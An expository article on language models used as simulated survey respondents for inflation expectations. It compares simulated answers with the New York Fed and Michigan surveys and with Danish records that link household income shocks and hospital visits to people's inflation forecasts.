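# Simulated survey respondents and the effect of personal circumstances on beliefs

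## Real and simulated expectations surveys

An expectations survey asks people what they think will happen, such as how fast prices will rise over the next year, whether their income will keep pace, and how likely they are to lose their job. Economists have gathered such answers since George Katona founded the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers in 1946, and central banks in Europe, Asia and North America now run their own surveys. In the past few years, researchers, central banks and polling firms have also begun to try language models in place of people. They describe a person to a model, tell it to answer as that person would, and record the reply as if it came from a survey. A model used this way is a simulated respondent, and the description it receives is a persona.

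People's expectations depend partly on their circumstances. Someone who has just taken a pay cut may see the year ahead differently from a neighbour who got a raise, and the Danish records discussed in the next section make it possible to measure by how much. The question is whether simulated respondents' answers differ in the same ways, or whether the model gives roughly the typical answer whatever the persona.

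### What the surveys ask, and who uses the answers

Central banks care about expectations because people act on them. A household that expects prices to jump may buy a car sooner or ask for higher pay, and if enough households do so, prices rise. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, said in 2004 that "an essential prerequisite to controlling inflation is to control inflation expectations". Armantier, Topa and colleagues quote the remark in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (2017) to explain why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York started its own monthly survey in 2013.

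The New York Fed's survey first asks whether there will be inflation or deflation over the next twelve months, then asks for a best guess at the rate. Respondents next assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. The bank's economists fit a curve to each person's ten probabilities and take its mean. The New York Fed's FAQ page, *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)*, explains that the headline figure is the median of those means because a few extreme answers barely move a median. The headline figure was 3.9% in September 2026, the highest since May 2023, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026). Fed officials had raised interest rates that month.

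Michigan's survey is broader and older. It has about 50 core questions and about 1,000 interviews a month, according to the University of Michigan's *Survey Description*, and its measures of consumer expectations feed into an official index of where the US economy is heading. It asks about "prices in general" without using the word "inflation". For the same September, its respondents expected prices to rise 4.6% over the coming year, according to the University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). The wording may explain some of the 0.7-point gap between the two surveys. Armantier and colleagues found that the "prices" question leads some people to think of particular things they buy, and that these people tend to give more extreme answers. Because two careful surveys of real people can differ this much in a single month, anyone checking whether simulated answers match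 "the public" has to say which survey they mean.

The surveys also differ in how often they interview the same person. A repeated cross-section interviews new people in each wave. It can track the average, or the gap between rich and poor, but if the average rises from 3% to 4%, it can't show whether everyone moved up a point or a few people moved much more. A panel interviews the same people repeatedly. In the New York Fed's rotating panel, about 1,200 household heads answer every month for up to twelve months, and newcomers replace those who leave. The bank's economists, writing on their blog, Liberty Street Economics, cited this panel design as a difference from comparable surveys. Most users treat the Michigan survey as a series of monthly snapshots, but it interviews some people a second time, so researchers can compare their answers with those they gave six to eight months earlier.

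Expectations surveys are expensive to run, and simulated respondents are appealing because they always reply. Hsu (2024) reports in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* that each completed Michigan phone interview had come to take more than 90 dialled numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time, which is why the survey moved to the web that year. The New York Fed pays $15 per completed questionnaire, and 46% of the household heads it invited in 2014 never finished the first one.

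### How to make a simulated respondent

Simulated surveys usually start with a real person's survey record. A template turns the fields of the record into sentences addressed to "you", which become the persona. The researcher adds the survey question, then an instruction to answer in a form that a program can read, and the model returns a number for each record. The standard procedure, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models* and similar work describe it, treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that such a person might give, and pools the draws into an estimate for the population.

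Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, print a full example built from a Michigan record. Shortened and paraphrased, it runs like this:

> You are a 62-year-old married man who heads a household in the American West. You have some college education but no degree, and no children at home. You live on $29,000 a year. Your own finances have improved since last year, but business in the country has got worse. Six months ago you expected prices to rise 2% over the following year and 2% a year in the longer run. It is November, and unemployment has lately been around 7.6%. How much will prices change over the coming year, and how much per year over the next five to ten years? Reply with two numbers only.

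The real man answered 3% and 2%. He had raised his short-run forecast by one percentage point and left the other unchanged, and a good simulated respondent would do the same.

The simulated answer depends heavily on what the persona includes. This one includes the man's own earlier forecasts, which are a strong hint about his current one. Without those forecasts and his views on his finances, the persona describes only an ageing married man on a low income in the West. Many men fit that description and hold very different opinions about prices, so the model has to fill in the rest.

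### The first proposal and an early warning

Argyle and co-authors proposed the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that a model has many biases, learned from the many groups whose writing it was trained on, rather than the single slant critics usually described, and that describing a person can elicit the matching bias. They wrote short first-person backstories containing demographic facts and had GPT-3 answer in character, which they called silicon sampling. Researchers can choose backstories that match the make-up of the population even though the model's training text does not. Argyle and co-authors used the term algorithmic fidelity for how well the answers reproduce the attitudes of the groups described and the relationships between those attitudes, and they found a good deal of it in GPT-3's answers on American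 politics.

Bisbee and co-authors published much less encouraging results in 2024. They took 7,530 real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a persona for each, including age, race, income, party and ideology. For each persona, the model rated feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) thirty times. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, which is a lenient test, and the groups came out in roughly the right order.

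But the simulated answers varied far less than the human ones. Bisbee and co-authors also ran the same regressions on both sets of answers. A regression estimates how much an answer shifts with each characteristic, such as income or age, while holding the others fixed. 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two sets, and about a third of those had the opposite sign, so a researcher would have drawn the opposite conclusion about who feels warmly towards whom. They also calculated how many people a new study would need to detect a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. The answer was 33 partisans using the simulated data and nearly ten times as many using the human data.

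GPT-3.5 is a very old model. Later sections test newer ones, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 among the thirteen that Huang and colleagues ran, but age is not the only issue. In one experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the right split between two answers was 70 to 30. The model described this split correctly when asked, but gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked for one answer at a time. This crowding around one value is called bunching (mode collapse in the technical literature), and a separate section covers its causes. Other results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that adding a country label to personas for a European survey raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52, a real gain but still far from 1.

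### Five properties and ten households

A simulated panel can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so it helps to consider five properties separately: the average, the spread, the gaps between groups, persistence and the response to an event. In a fictional example, ten households forecast inflation over the coming year, in percent, and a researcher makes a simulated respondent from each household's record. Households 3 and 6 then learn of a steep rent rise. A month after the first survey, the households and the simulated respondents all answer again.

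| Household | Income | Real, wave 1 | Simulated, wave 1 | Real, wave 2 | Simulated, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | higher | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (rent rise) | higher | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | lower | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | higher | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 (rent rise) | lower | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | higher | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | lower | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | lower | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
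| 10 | lower | 11 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the first wave, the real and simulated responses both have a mean of exactly 4, but the real median is 3 and the simulated median is 4. The simulation therefore looks more accurate when judged by means than by medians, which are the figures the New York Fed publishes.

Spread is how far individual answers lie from one another, usually measured by the standard deviation. It is 3.2 points for the real households and 0.6 for the simulated ones. Three real households expect inflation of 6% or more, while no simulated household expects more than 5%. A central bank relying on the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that an average of 4% reflects mild worry in every household rather than alarm in a few.

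A group gap is the difference between the average answers of two groups. In the real column, lower earners expect 6% and higher earners 2%, a gap of 4 points. The simulated gap has the right sign but is only 0.8 points, partly because the simulated answers vary so little. With two groups of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average variance inside the groups plus a quarter of the squared gap, so the gap can never exceed twice the standard deviation. For the simulated answers, that limit is about 1.3 points, so they could not produce a gap of 4 however they were divided between the groups.

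A simulated survey can match the average and spread of real forecasts but miss their link with income. If the real forecasts are shuffled at random among the ten households, the average and spread do not change, but the link with income disappears. Models can also exaggerate gaps between groups. In the test by Bisbee and co-authors, the simulated Democrats and Republicans varied too little within each party and differed too much from each other. Real gaps can also change when the overall figure barely moves. In October 2026, Michigan's sentiment index fell by only 1.8 points, but sentiment among lower-income consumers dropped steeply.

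Persistence is the tendency of a person to stay optimistic or pessimistic from one survey wave to the next, so measuring it requires a panel. One measure is the correlation between the two waves, which is close to 1 when households keep their relative positions and close to 0 when their first answers do not predict their second. The correlation is 0.91 for the real households and 0.23 for the simulated ones. This difference matters because a household that stays pessimistic for a year may give up on buying a home, while households that are pessimistic only briefly may still buy one.

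The response to an event is the change in a person's answer after something happens to them or they learn something. Subtracting the average change among unaffected households from the average change among affected households isolates this response. The two real households with a rent rise moved up by 3 points and the others did not move on average, so the response is 3. The simulated response is 0.5, which could be chance in a sample this small. The average answers now differ too, at 4.6 for the real households and 4.1 for the simulated ones, and a check made only in a month without such events would have missed these differences.

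Economists increasingly think their models need to capture how beliefs vary with people's circumstances, which a single average would miss. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that models of economies with rich and poor households should stop assuming that everyone forecasts prices as the model would, and should draw on survey evidence about how people form their beliefs. Simulated respondents could supply such evidence cheaply, including for questions that no survey has covered. But if they remove most of the differences in beliefs, the model's households will have very different incomes and nearly identical beliefs, and its forecast of who cuts spending after a shock will be wrong.

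The response to an event is the property a persona is least likely to capture by default. A persona built from age, sex, income bracket and region is the same the day before a rent rise and the day after, so the model can't respond to the rise unless the researcher writes it into the persona.

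## What Danish records show about income changes, hospital visits and inflation forecasts

A researcher who writes a pay cut into a persona needs to know how much the simulated inflation forecast should change. The best measure of how much real forecasts change comes from Denmark, where *Beliefs About the Economy are Excessively Sensitive to Household-Level Shocks* (Taubinsky, Butera and colleagues, 2026) linked a monthly survey of expectations to each respondent's government tax and hospital records. People whose income had fallen expected higher national inflation than people whose income had risen, even though one household's income has almost no connection with national inflation.

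### Linking survey answers to records

Each month Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, draws 1,500 residents aged 16 to 74 at random from the civil register. It writes to them through the digital mailbox that Danes use for official post, sends reminders and finally telephones. About 64% answer. Respondents say how they expect consumer prices to change over the next twelve months and then give a percentage. They also say how they believe prices have changed over the past twelve months, an answer called the backcast. Finally, they rate how they expect their household's finances to change over the coming year, on a five-point scale from "a lot worse" to "a lot better".

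Every Danish resident has an identity number, so the economists could link each person's answers to their tax records. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so the income figures don't depend on anyone's memory. The main sample covers people aged 25 to 60 from 2012 to 2019, which leaves out most people starting work or retiring. The economists also dropped people with substantial self-employment income, people who skipped key questions and the most extreme income changes. Of 92,397 responses, 35,050 remained.

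For someone interviewed in May 2016, the recent income change is the log of household income in 2015 minus the log of household income in 2014. This difference is close to a percentage change, so 0.10 means a rise of roughly 10%. Both years end before the interview, so the change always comes before the forecast.

The Danes in the sample forecast inflation of 3.0% on average, but the inflation that followed averaged 0.7%. Households in many countries also overestimate inflation in surveys. The Danish study tests whether the size of a person's error depends on what has happened to them.

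### The test

The benchmark is rational expectations, an assumption that John Muth proposed in 1961 and that Moll wants economists to drop. In the wording Moll quotes, people's expectations tend to centre on "the prediction of the theory", given the information they have. Taubinsky and colleagues test a fairly forgiving version, in which a rational person may know very little about the economy but uses that knowledge correctly and starts with a correct idea of how events usually go together.

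They ran two regressions on the same people:

> actual inflation over the next year = a + b × X + error

> forecast inflation over the next year = c + f × X + error

X is something that happened to the household, such as its change in log income. The coefficient b measures how actual inflation varies with X, and f measures how forecasts vary with X.

If people know their own X, rational expectations require f = b. A rational forecast can be wrong, but its errors can't be related to anything the forecaster knew. Suppose Danes with pay cuts forecast inflation half a percentage point too high on average, while everyone else is right on average. Rational forecasters with pay cuts would have subtracted that half point, because doing so would make their forecasts more accurate on average.

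The coefficient f is the covariance of the forecast with X, divided by the variance of X, and b is the covariance of actual inflation with X, divided by the same variance. Actual inflation equals the rational forecast plus an error that is uncorrelated with X, so f and b are equal. Random mistakes in answering are also uncorrelated with X, so they don't change the result.

The equality can fail for innocent reasons when people only partly know X, as with next year's raise. Suppose a person sees X through random noise with variance N. Write V for the variance of household income changes and C for the covariance between the country's average income change and inflation. Then b is C/V, but f is C/(V + N), because a sensible person gives less weight to a noisy signal. The gap between them can never be larger than C/V, ignoring the sign. C in turn can't exceed S × P, where S is the standard deviation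 of the average income change and P is the standard deviation of inflation. A more general version also covers people who follow only their income after inflation, or who see only part of the change:

> size of (f − b) ≤ the larger of 2SP/V and (SP + P²)/V

The bound is small when V is large compared with S and P. Most changes in a household's income, such as those from a promotion or a lost contract, are unrelated to the national average, so V should be much larger than S and P.

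### Income changes and forecasts

The table gives the coefficients for three measures of a household's circumstances. The coefficients in the forecast and backcast columns control for age, education, sex, number of children and past income level.

| Measure of household income | Actual inflation, next year | Forecast | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change in log income | 0.008 | −0.674 | −0.862 |
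| Expected change in finances, per step on the five-point scale | −0.009 | −0.320 | −0.312 |
| Later change in log income, from the year before the interview to the year after | −0.027 | −0.358 | −0.510 |

Recent income changes have practically no relationship with the inflation that followed. This is also true in records for the whole population from 1991 to 2019, about 62 million observations, where the coefficient is 0.034. However, people whose incomes had recently risen more tended to forecast lower inflation. The coefficient for forecasts is −0.674, with a standard error of 0.140, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

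The effect is still modest for any one person. A 10% fall in income is associated with an inflation forecast about 0.07 points higher, far less than the 3-point response in the fictional ten-household example. Individual forecasts in the Danish sample have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and recent income changes account for well under 1% of that variation. A simulated survey could therefore leave out income changes and still match the spread of real answers almost exactly.

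The economists used a placebo test to check whether pessimistic people simply have slower income growth, in which case a pay cut would not be the cause of their pessimism. They repeated the regression using income changes over spans of one to four years that had ended six years before the interview. If slow income growth were just a trait of pessimists, these old changes would also predict forecasts. The four coefficients ranged from −0.065 to 0.143, and none differed significantly from zero at the 5% level.

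The link between income changes and inflation forecasts could also arise because a local slump cuts people's incomes while changing local prices. This is less of a concern for public employees, because the finance ministry sets their pay, and their forecasts show nearly the same pattern, with a coefficient of −0.570. Changes in savings and net wealth matter much less than changes in income, perhaps because people notice them less.

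The result is weaker among college graduates, whose coefficient is −0.308, against −0.899 for everyone else. Taubinsky and colleagues call the graduate figure marginally significant, but it is only one and a half standard errors from zero, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Graduates' backcasts still vary clearly with their recent income, and their forecasts vary clearly with how they expect their finances to change. A simulated survey that matched the overall coefficient but gave graduates and non-graduates the same response would miss this difference.

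### Income that has not arrived yet

People know something about their future income, and their survey answers reflect it. Those who expected their finances to get a lot better later had income growth 13 log points higher than those who expected them to get a lot worse. Each step towards optimism on the five-point scale goes with an inflation forecast 0.32 points lower, while actual inflation barely differs. The strict test applies here without any bound, because people can't put information they don't have into their own survey answers.

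Across 104,128 Michigan survey interviews from 1980 to 2019, each step towards optimism on a similar three-point question went with an inflation forecast 0.63 points lower. When the economists used the survey's second interviews to compare each person only with themselves, the difference fell to 0.26 points. So more than half of the link reflects lasting differences between optimists and pessimists, which the previous section called persistence. The rest reflects changes of mind in the same person, which look more like a response to events.

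The tax records also show the income that people later received. The test based on this later income is the one that needs the bound, and the published bound looks too low. Taubinsky and colleagues put it at 0.042 for later income changes and 0.02 for recent ones, far below the gaps between f and b of 0.33 and 0.68. These bounds assume that household income changes have a standard deviation of 0.54 to 0.58. Elsewhere in the same paper, 13 log points equal 0.77 of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17. More than nine in ten respondents also had a recent income change of 20 log points or less, which fits the smaller standard deviation much better.

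The correction matters because calculating the bound involves dividing by the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the bound for recent income changes rises to about 0.22, and the gap of 0.68 is still three times as large. For later income changes, the bound rises to about 0.42, above the gap of 0.33, so that test would no longer reject rational expectations. The evidence on expected income would then come mainly from the five-point question.

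### Memories of past inflation

The most revealing part of the study is the backcasts, respondents' estimates of past inflation. A household's pay cut can't have changed last year's published inflation rate, yet people whose income had recently fallen or was about to fall remembered higher inflation. Among the same respondents, income changes affected backcasts more than forecasts for all three measures of income.

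People who will get a raise next year give lower estimates of past inflation, even though that raise doesn't change what they could afford last year. This rules out some simple explanations, such as respondents misreading a question about prices as a question about what they can afford.

Forecasts also seem to depend on backcasts, which are people's estimates of recent inflation. When the economists compared only people with the same backcast, the coefficient on recent income shrank from −0.674 to −0.195, and the coefficient on later income shrank from −0.358 to roughly zero. Differences in backcasts therefore account for most of the link between income and forecasts, though they may not cause it.

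### Emergency-room visits

A defender of rational expectations could look for some subtle link between a person's pay and prices. It is harder to link a child's broken arm to prices, especially because Danish emergency rooms are free and the family learns nothing about prices from a visit.

The economists used hospital records for 2008 to 2018 and 95,637 survey responses from adults of all ages. They compared people whose families had made the same number of emergency visits over the whole period, but only some of whose families had made one in the month of the interview. Statistics Denmark picks its sample at random each month, so chance determined whether the invitation arrived near the visit. This comparison is closer to an experiment than any in the income data.

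A hospital visit in the survey month raised people's inflation answers by 0.20 points, pooling forecasts and backcasts (recollections of past inflation). Most of this came from backcasts, which rose by 0.34 points. Forecasts rose by only 0.06, which is too little to be firm evidence by itself. Families with a visit were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to answer the survey. For this to explain the result, the people who dropped out would have needed inflation answers nearly 8 points above average, which seems unlikely.

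### Affect-cued recall

Taubinsky and colleagues explain these findings with affect-cued recall, the idea that people more easily recall memories that match their current mood. A fall in income or a night in the emergency room leaves someone upset. Most people dislike price rises, so their memories of high inflation are unpleasant too, and come to mind more easily when they are upset. When the survey asks about inflation over the past year, the person draws on those memories and gives a high backcast, then bases the forecast on it.

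The economists' model puts this in two equations:

> backcast = best estimate of past inflation − ω × A

> forecast = best estimate of future inflation − ρ × ω × A

A is how good the household's news feels relative to how the person would feel about past inflation. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, grows with the influence of mood on memory and shrinks as the person knows more about past inflation, so it is zero for someone who knows the official figure exactly. That would fit the weaker response among graduates. The parameter ρ, also between 0 and 1, is how much people can learn about future inflation from past inflation, so forecasts should move less than backcasts.

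If ρ were the same for every kind of event, the forecast response would always be the same fraction of the backcast response. The estimated fraction is about 0.7 for recent income, 0.8 for expected finances, 0.4 for later income and 0.2 for emergency visits. These estimates have wide margins of error, but a single ρ does not obviously fit all four.

Some of the evidence is more directly about mood. The economists asked 3,744 Danes and 1,523 Americans which situations led them to remember periods of very high or very low inflation. They randomly presented each situation in a pleasant or an unpleasant version, such as feeling secure or worried about one's job. When the tone of a financial situation matched the kind of inflation, Danes were 33% more likely to say it influenced their memory "a lot", and Americans 74% more likely. In Denmark, people whose wellbeing had worsened also forecast higher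 inflation than others whose finances had changed in the same way. That link was weaker among the Americans and could be due to chance after controlling for age, income and similar traits.

These answers record what people believe about their own memories, and nobody observed what they remembered after a real pay cut. The tax and hospital records don't measure mood. The case for the mechanism is therefore indirect and depends largely on ruling out other explanations. Overestimating how much their own income reveals about the economy could explain the results only if people treated it as at least ten times more informative than it is. Associating high inflation with hard times wouldn't explain the hospital result.

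It is harder to dismiss the simpler explanation that upset people give gloomier answers to any question, with no memories involved. Taubinsky and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why backcasts (estimates of past inflation) move more than forecasts. However, backcasts already vary more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points against 3.1, which could account for part of the extra movement. The link between personal events and beliefs is well established in these data, but the role of memory is plausible and unproven.

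### Other experiences that shape beliefs

In an earlier study, published in 2016, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used decades of Michigan survey data to show that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. Younger people have fewer years to draw on, so a burst of inflation changes their forecasts more. In the 1970s this opened a wide gap between the forecasts of the young and the old. Malmendier and other colleagues point out in *Investor Experiences and Financial Market Dynamics* (2016) that a shock that affects all age groups can therefore make their beliefs diverge.

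Theresa Kuchler and Basit Zafar found something similar with housing and jobs in a 2019 article based on the New York Fed's panel. People whose local house prices had risen expected faster house price growth nationwide, and people who became unemployed grew more pessimistic about national unemployment. Respondents relied on these experiences whether or not they were informative. Less sophisticated respondents did so more, which is similar to the Danish finding that graduates responded less.

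In a 2020 article on lasting differences in status, Sreyoshi Das, Camelia Kuhnen and Stefan Nagel found that people with higher incomes or more education were more optimistic about business conditions, unemployment and share prices, and that the gap narrowed in recessions. Comparison with professional forecasters suggested that poorer people were too pessimistic, rather than richer people too optimistic.

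Simulated respondents should reproduce the gaps by age, income and education more easily, since personas normally include those traits. House prices and job losses, like the rent rise in the previous section, have to be added to the persona.

### The same test for simulated respondents

The equivalent test for a simulated respondent is simple to describe. Take one persona and write two versions that are identical except for the event. In one, the household's income was 20% lower last year than the year before, and in the other it was unchanged. Ask both for a forecast and a backcast, many times each, and average the answers. Then divide the difference between the averages by the change in log income:

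> simulated f = (average forecast with the event − average forecast without it) ÷ change in log income

Suppose the simulated inflation forecasts average 3.20% with a 20% fall in income and 3.08% without it. A 20% fall is a log change of −0.22, so the simulated coefficient is 0.12 ÷ −0.22, or about −0.54. Averaging over personas that match the make-up of the Danish sample gives a single coefficient to compare with the one from the Danish data.

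Both versions of a simulated persona answer in the same month, so they are best compared with Danes interviewed in the same month. The coefficient for these Danes is slightly smaller than the headline result, at −0.563 for forecasts and −0.725 for backcasts. Allowing for sampling error, a simulated forecast coefficient between about −0.83 and −0.29 would be consistent with the Danish data.

A coefficient of zero may mean that the language model is answering as a rational forecaster would, since one household's pay cut is not evidence about national prices. Such a model would forecast well but imitate people poorly. A coefficient of −3 would be a different failure, because the model would be exaggerating how much losing income raises people's inflation forecasts.

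The two figures aren't perfectly comparable because the Danish one comes from comparing different people (only 467 respondents answered the survey more than once), while the simulated one comes from comparing a persona with itself. In the Michigan data, comparing people with themselves more than halved the link between expected finances and forecasts. The true target for a simulated respondent could therefore be closer to zero than −0.563, although the placebo with old income changes suggests that lasting differences between people matter less in the Danish result.

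Hospital visits avoid much of this problem. The Danish comparison holds a family's total number of visits fixed and varies only the timing, which a pair of personas can copy exactly. Each would mention one emergency room visit, this month for one persona and two years ago for the other. The recent visit should raise backcasts by about 0.34 points and forecasts by about 0.06. Dating the fall in income to seven years ago would provide a simulated placebo, which should have no effect. It would also test whether the model reacts to the event or to any mention of bad news.

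Each version needs many runs because the effects are small. If a model answers only in whole numbers, a 20% fall in income should raise its answer by one point in about 13 runs out of 100, so a single pair of answers would usually show no change. Models can also change their answers even when the persona's circumstances stay the same. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two independent answers from the same persona with answers that real people gave ten days apart. The real answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With a Qwen model, the rate was 14.9% to 18.1% for existing persona methods and 7.4% for a new method. With a Gemma model, the new method's rate was only 0.4%. A researcher who ran each version once could easily mistake random variation for a response to the change in circumstances, or miss a real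 response.

Economists who build simulated economies already compare a run that includes a shock with a matched run that doesn't. *Economic World Model* (2026) recommends using the same starting conditions and random seed for both runs. It also notes that researchers can judge only whether the simulated response looks plausible, because they have no observed response to compare it with. The Danish estimates provide that comparison for income changes and hospital visits.

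No study appears to have run this test, which pairs a household's own income change or hospital visit with its inflation forecast and backcast. Some studies come close. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) compares inflation forecasts from different personas to see whether having lived through inflation matters, which is nearer to Malmendier and Nagel's question. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) puts personas through events such as unemployment and chronic illness and then retests them, but on personality. Other studies have given simulated households economy-wide shocks or news about income, or scored models against what real people earned and spent after losing a job. Later sections cover both kinds.

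## A simulated copy of the New York Fed's consumer panel

In the Danish records, income changes accounted for well under 1% of the variation in inflation forecasts. Much of the rest probably comes from lasting differences between people, since some respondents expect high inflation month after month and others never do. In *Representative Agents in Disguise*, Rillo (2025) tested whether simulated respondents differ in this lasting way by building a simulated version of the New York Fed's panel. The simulated members mostly agreed with one another and revised their forecasts together.

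### Building the panel

Rillo drew 200 personas from people who had answered the New York Fed's survey in 2022 and 2023. Each persona consisted of demographic facts such as age, sex, education and income. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, answered for every persona in thirteen monthly waves, for a total of 2,600 sets of answers. Rillo named the survey month in each prompt and told the model not to use anything that happened later. A later section covers Rillo's separate test of whether models obey this instruction. The questions followed the real survey's wording on inflation and national house prices, and Rillo analysed the forecasts for the next twelve months.

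Nearly every prompt also included a local news story. Rillo took the stories from a large archive of American local newspapers, television and radio stations, and kept those that mentioned economic topics. For each persona and month, a program picked one story at random from the persona's commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market. About 64% of the prompts had a story from the persona's own zone, 32% had one from a neighbouring zone, and 3% had none.

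The prompt contained nothing from earlier months, so if a persona forecast 8% inflation in June, the July prompt did not include that forecast. Rillo also instructed the model to "Answer as a typical person might", which is an odd instruction in a study of how people differ. The paper reports no run without that instruction.

### Separating people from months

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast inflation in two successive months. Anna answers 2% and then 3%, while Ben answers 8% and then 9%. Knowing who answered helps a lot in guessing these forecasts, because Anna averages 2.5% and Ben 8.5%, but knowing the month barely helps, because the monthly averages are 5% and 6%. If the same four numbers were rearranged so that Anna answered 2% and then 8%, and Ben 3% and then 9%, knowing the month would help a lot and knowing the person would barely help.

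Economists measure this with fixed effects. A regression with individual fixed effects predicts each answer from that person's average across all months, while one with time fixed effects predicts it from everyone's average in that month. The R² of each regression is the share of the total variation it explains. In the first version of the example, individual effects explain 97% of the variation and time effects 3%. In the second version, individual effects explain 3% and time effects 97%.

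Rillo ran these regressions on the real panel and then on the simulated one. The real data cover June 2013 to December 2024 and include only the roughly 15,400 people who had answered at least five times. In an appendix, Rillo repeats the simulation with 70 personas and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that Google released in 2025.

| Share of variation explained | Inflation: person | Inflation: month | House prices: person | House prices: month |
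|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 47.2% | 1.8% | 52.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.0% | 36.9% | 3.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 24.9% | 5.6% | 58.0% |

Person and month together explain 47.8% of the variation in real inflation forecasts and 42.9% of the variation in Llama's. These totals are similar, but real respondents differ mainly because some are persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic, whereas the simulated respondents' forecasts rise and fall together. Checking only the total would therefore make the simulation look more accurate than it is. Rillo's title refers to this pattern, since a representative agent in economics is a single average household that stands in for the whole population.

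Real people also have lasting differences in their beliefs about subjects other than inflation. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), a review that Rillo co-wrote, describes the same pattern among individual investors, professional fund managers and firms. Among individual investors, traits such as age and wealth explain only 2% to 7% of the lasting differences. Nobody can explain the rest well, so nobody knows what to write in a persona to reproduce it.

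### How much of the gap is the prompt's fault

Individual effects always explain some variation, even when people don't really differ. If each persona gave thirteen random answers, the personas' averages would still differ slightly, and those differences would explain one-thirteenth of the variation that month effects don't. For Llama's inflation forecasts, that is 4.9% of the total variation, so the 6.0% in the table is hardly more than chance would produce. For house prices, chance alone would give 2.8%, and the actual figure is 3.1%.

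The figures for real respondents also partly reflect chance, because each person answered between five and twelve times. After correcting for this, lasting differences between respondents explain 34% to 42% of the variation in inflation forecasts. The same correction leaves about 1% for Llama, so the contrast is even sharper than in the published figures.

However, no model could have come close to 47% with these prompts. Demographic facts are nearly the only part of a persona's prompt that stays the same from month to month, and in the real panel they explain just 4.1% of the variation in inflation forecasts. If a perfect simulator drew its answer each month at random from the real people who fitted the persona's description, individual effects would explain about 11% of the variation in its answers, partly by chance. Llama's 6% should be judged against that 11%.

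Rillo suggests that demographics have little to explain because the lasting differences between personas are weak. But in this design, those differences seem to be weak because the model made little use of the demographic facts and the prompt included almost nothing else that could make one persona differ from another for a whole year. The result still matters in practice because many researchers build personas from a few demographic facts. However, it shows more about the limits of such personas than about what language models can do.

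Months explain a large share for a different reason, which is that the simulated answers vary much less than the real ones. Rillo doesn't report the standard deviation of the simulated answers, but it can be estimated from the standard errors in the regressions. With equal numbers of men and women, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly the standard deviation of the answers divided by half the square root of their number. For the real inflation forecasts, this gives a standard deviation of 11.2 points, which matches the published figure. For Llama's forecasts, it gives about 1.8 points.

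The personas' answers differ so little that even an ordinary movement in their average accounts for much of the variation. Llama exaggerated the movement in house-price expectations but not in inflation expectations. The standard deviation of its monthly average was about 3 points for house prices, against 1.7 for real people, and about 1.1 points for inflation, against about 1.5 for the real average over eleven years. The next section explains why the personas' answers differ so little.

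### Averages over time

The simulated averages moved broadly with the real ones. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices. Rillo considers these results close to those of earlier work with news-based prompts.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on thirteen months. If the months were independent, the plausible range would be about 0.4 to 0.9 for inflation and from slightly below zero to about 0.8 for house prices, so the house-price match could be luck. But the months are not independent. If the simulated year began in June 2022, it covers a steep fall in American inflation, from about 9% to 3%, and any two series that fall over the same year will correlate. A correlation also doesn't show whether the simulated average is too high or too low in every month.

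### Gaps between groups

Rillo next regressed the twelve-month forecasts on age, education, income and sex. Each coefficient is the difference in percentage points between a group's forecasts and those of its comparison group.

| Expected inflation, difference in points | Real respondents | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | −2.07 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| College degree, compared with high school | −3.63 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
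| Some college, compared with high school | −1.81 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Income $50,000–$100,000, compared with under $50,000 | −1.72 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Income $100,000 or more, compared with under $50,000 | −2.47 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Aged 40 to 60, compared with under 40 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Llama reproduced the direction of most gaps but only about a tenth of their size. Only its gaps for men and for the highest earners were statistically significant at the 5% level. The small sample can't explain why the gaps were so small, because the margin of error on Llama's college gap is about a quarter of a point either way and the real gap is 3.6 points. For house prices, real college graduates expected 2.3 points less growth than people with a high-school education, and the highest earners expected 2.7 points less than the lowest. Llama's college gap was again zero, and its highest earners expected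 slightly more growth than its lowest.

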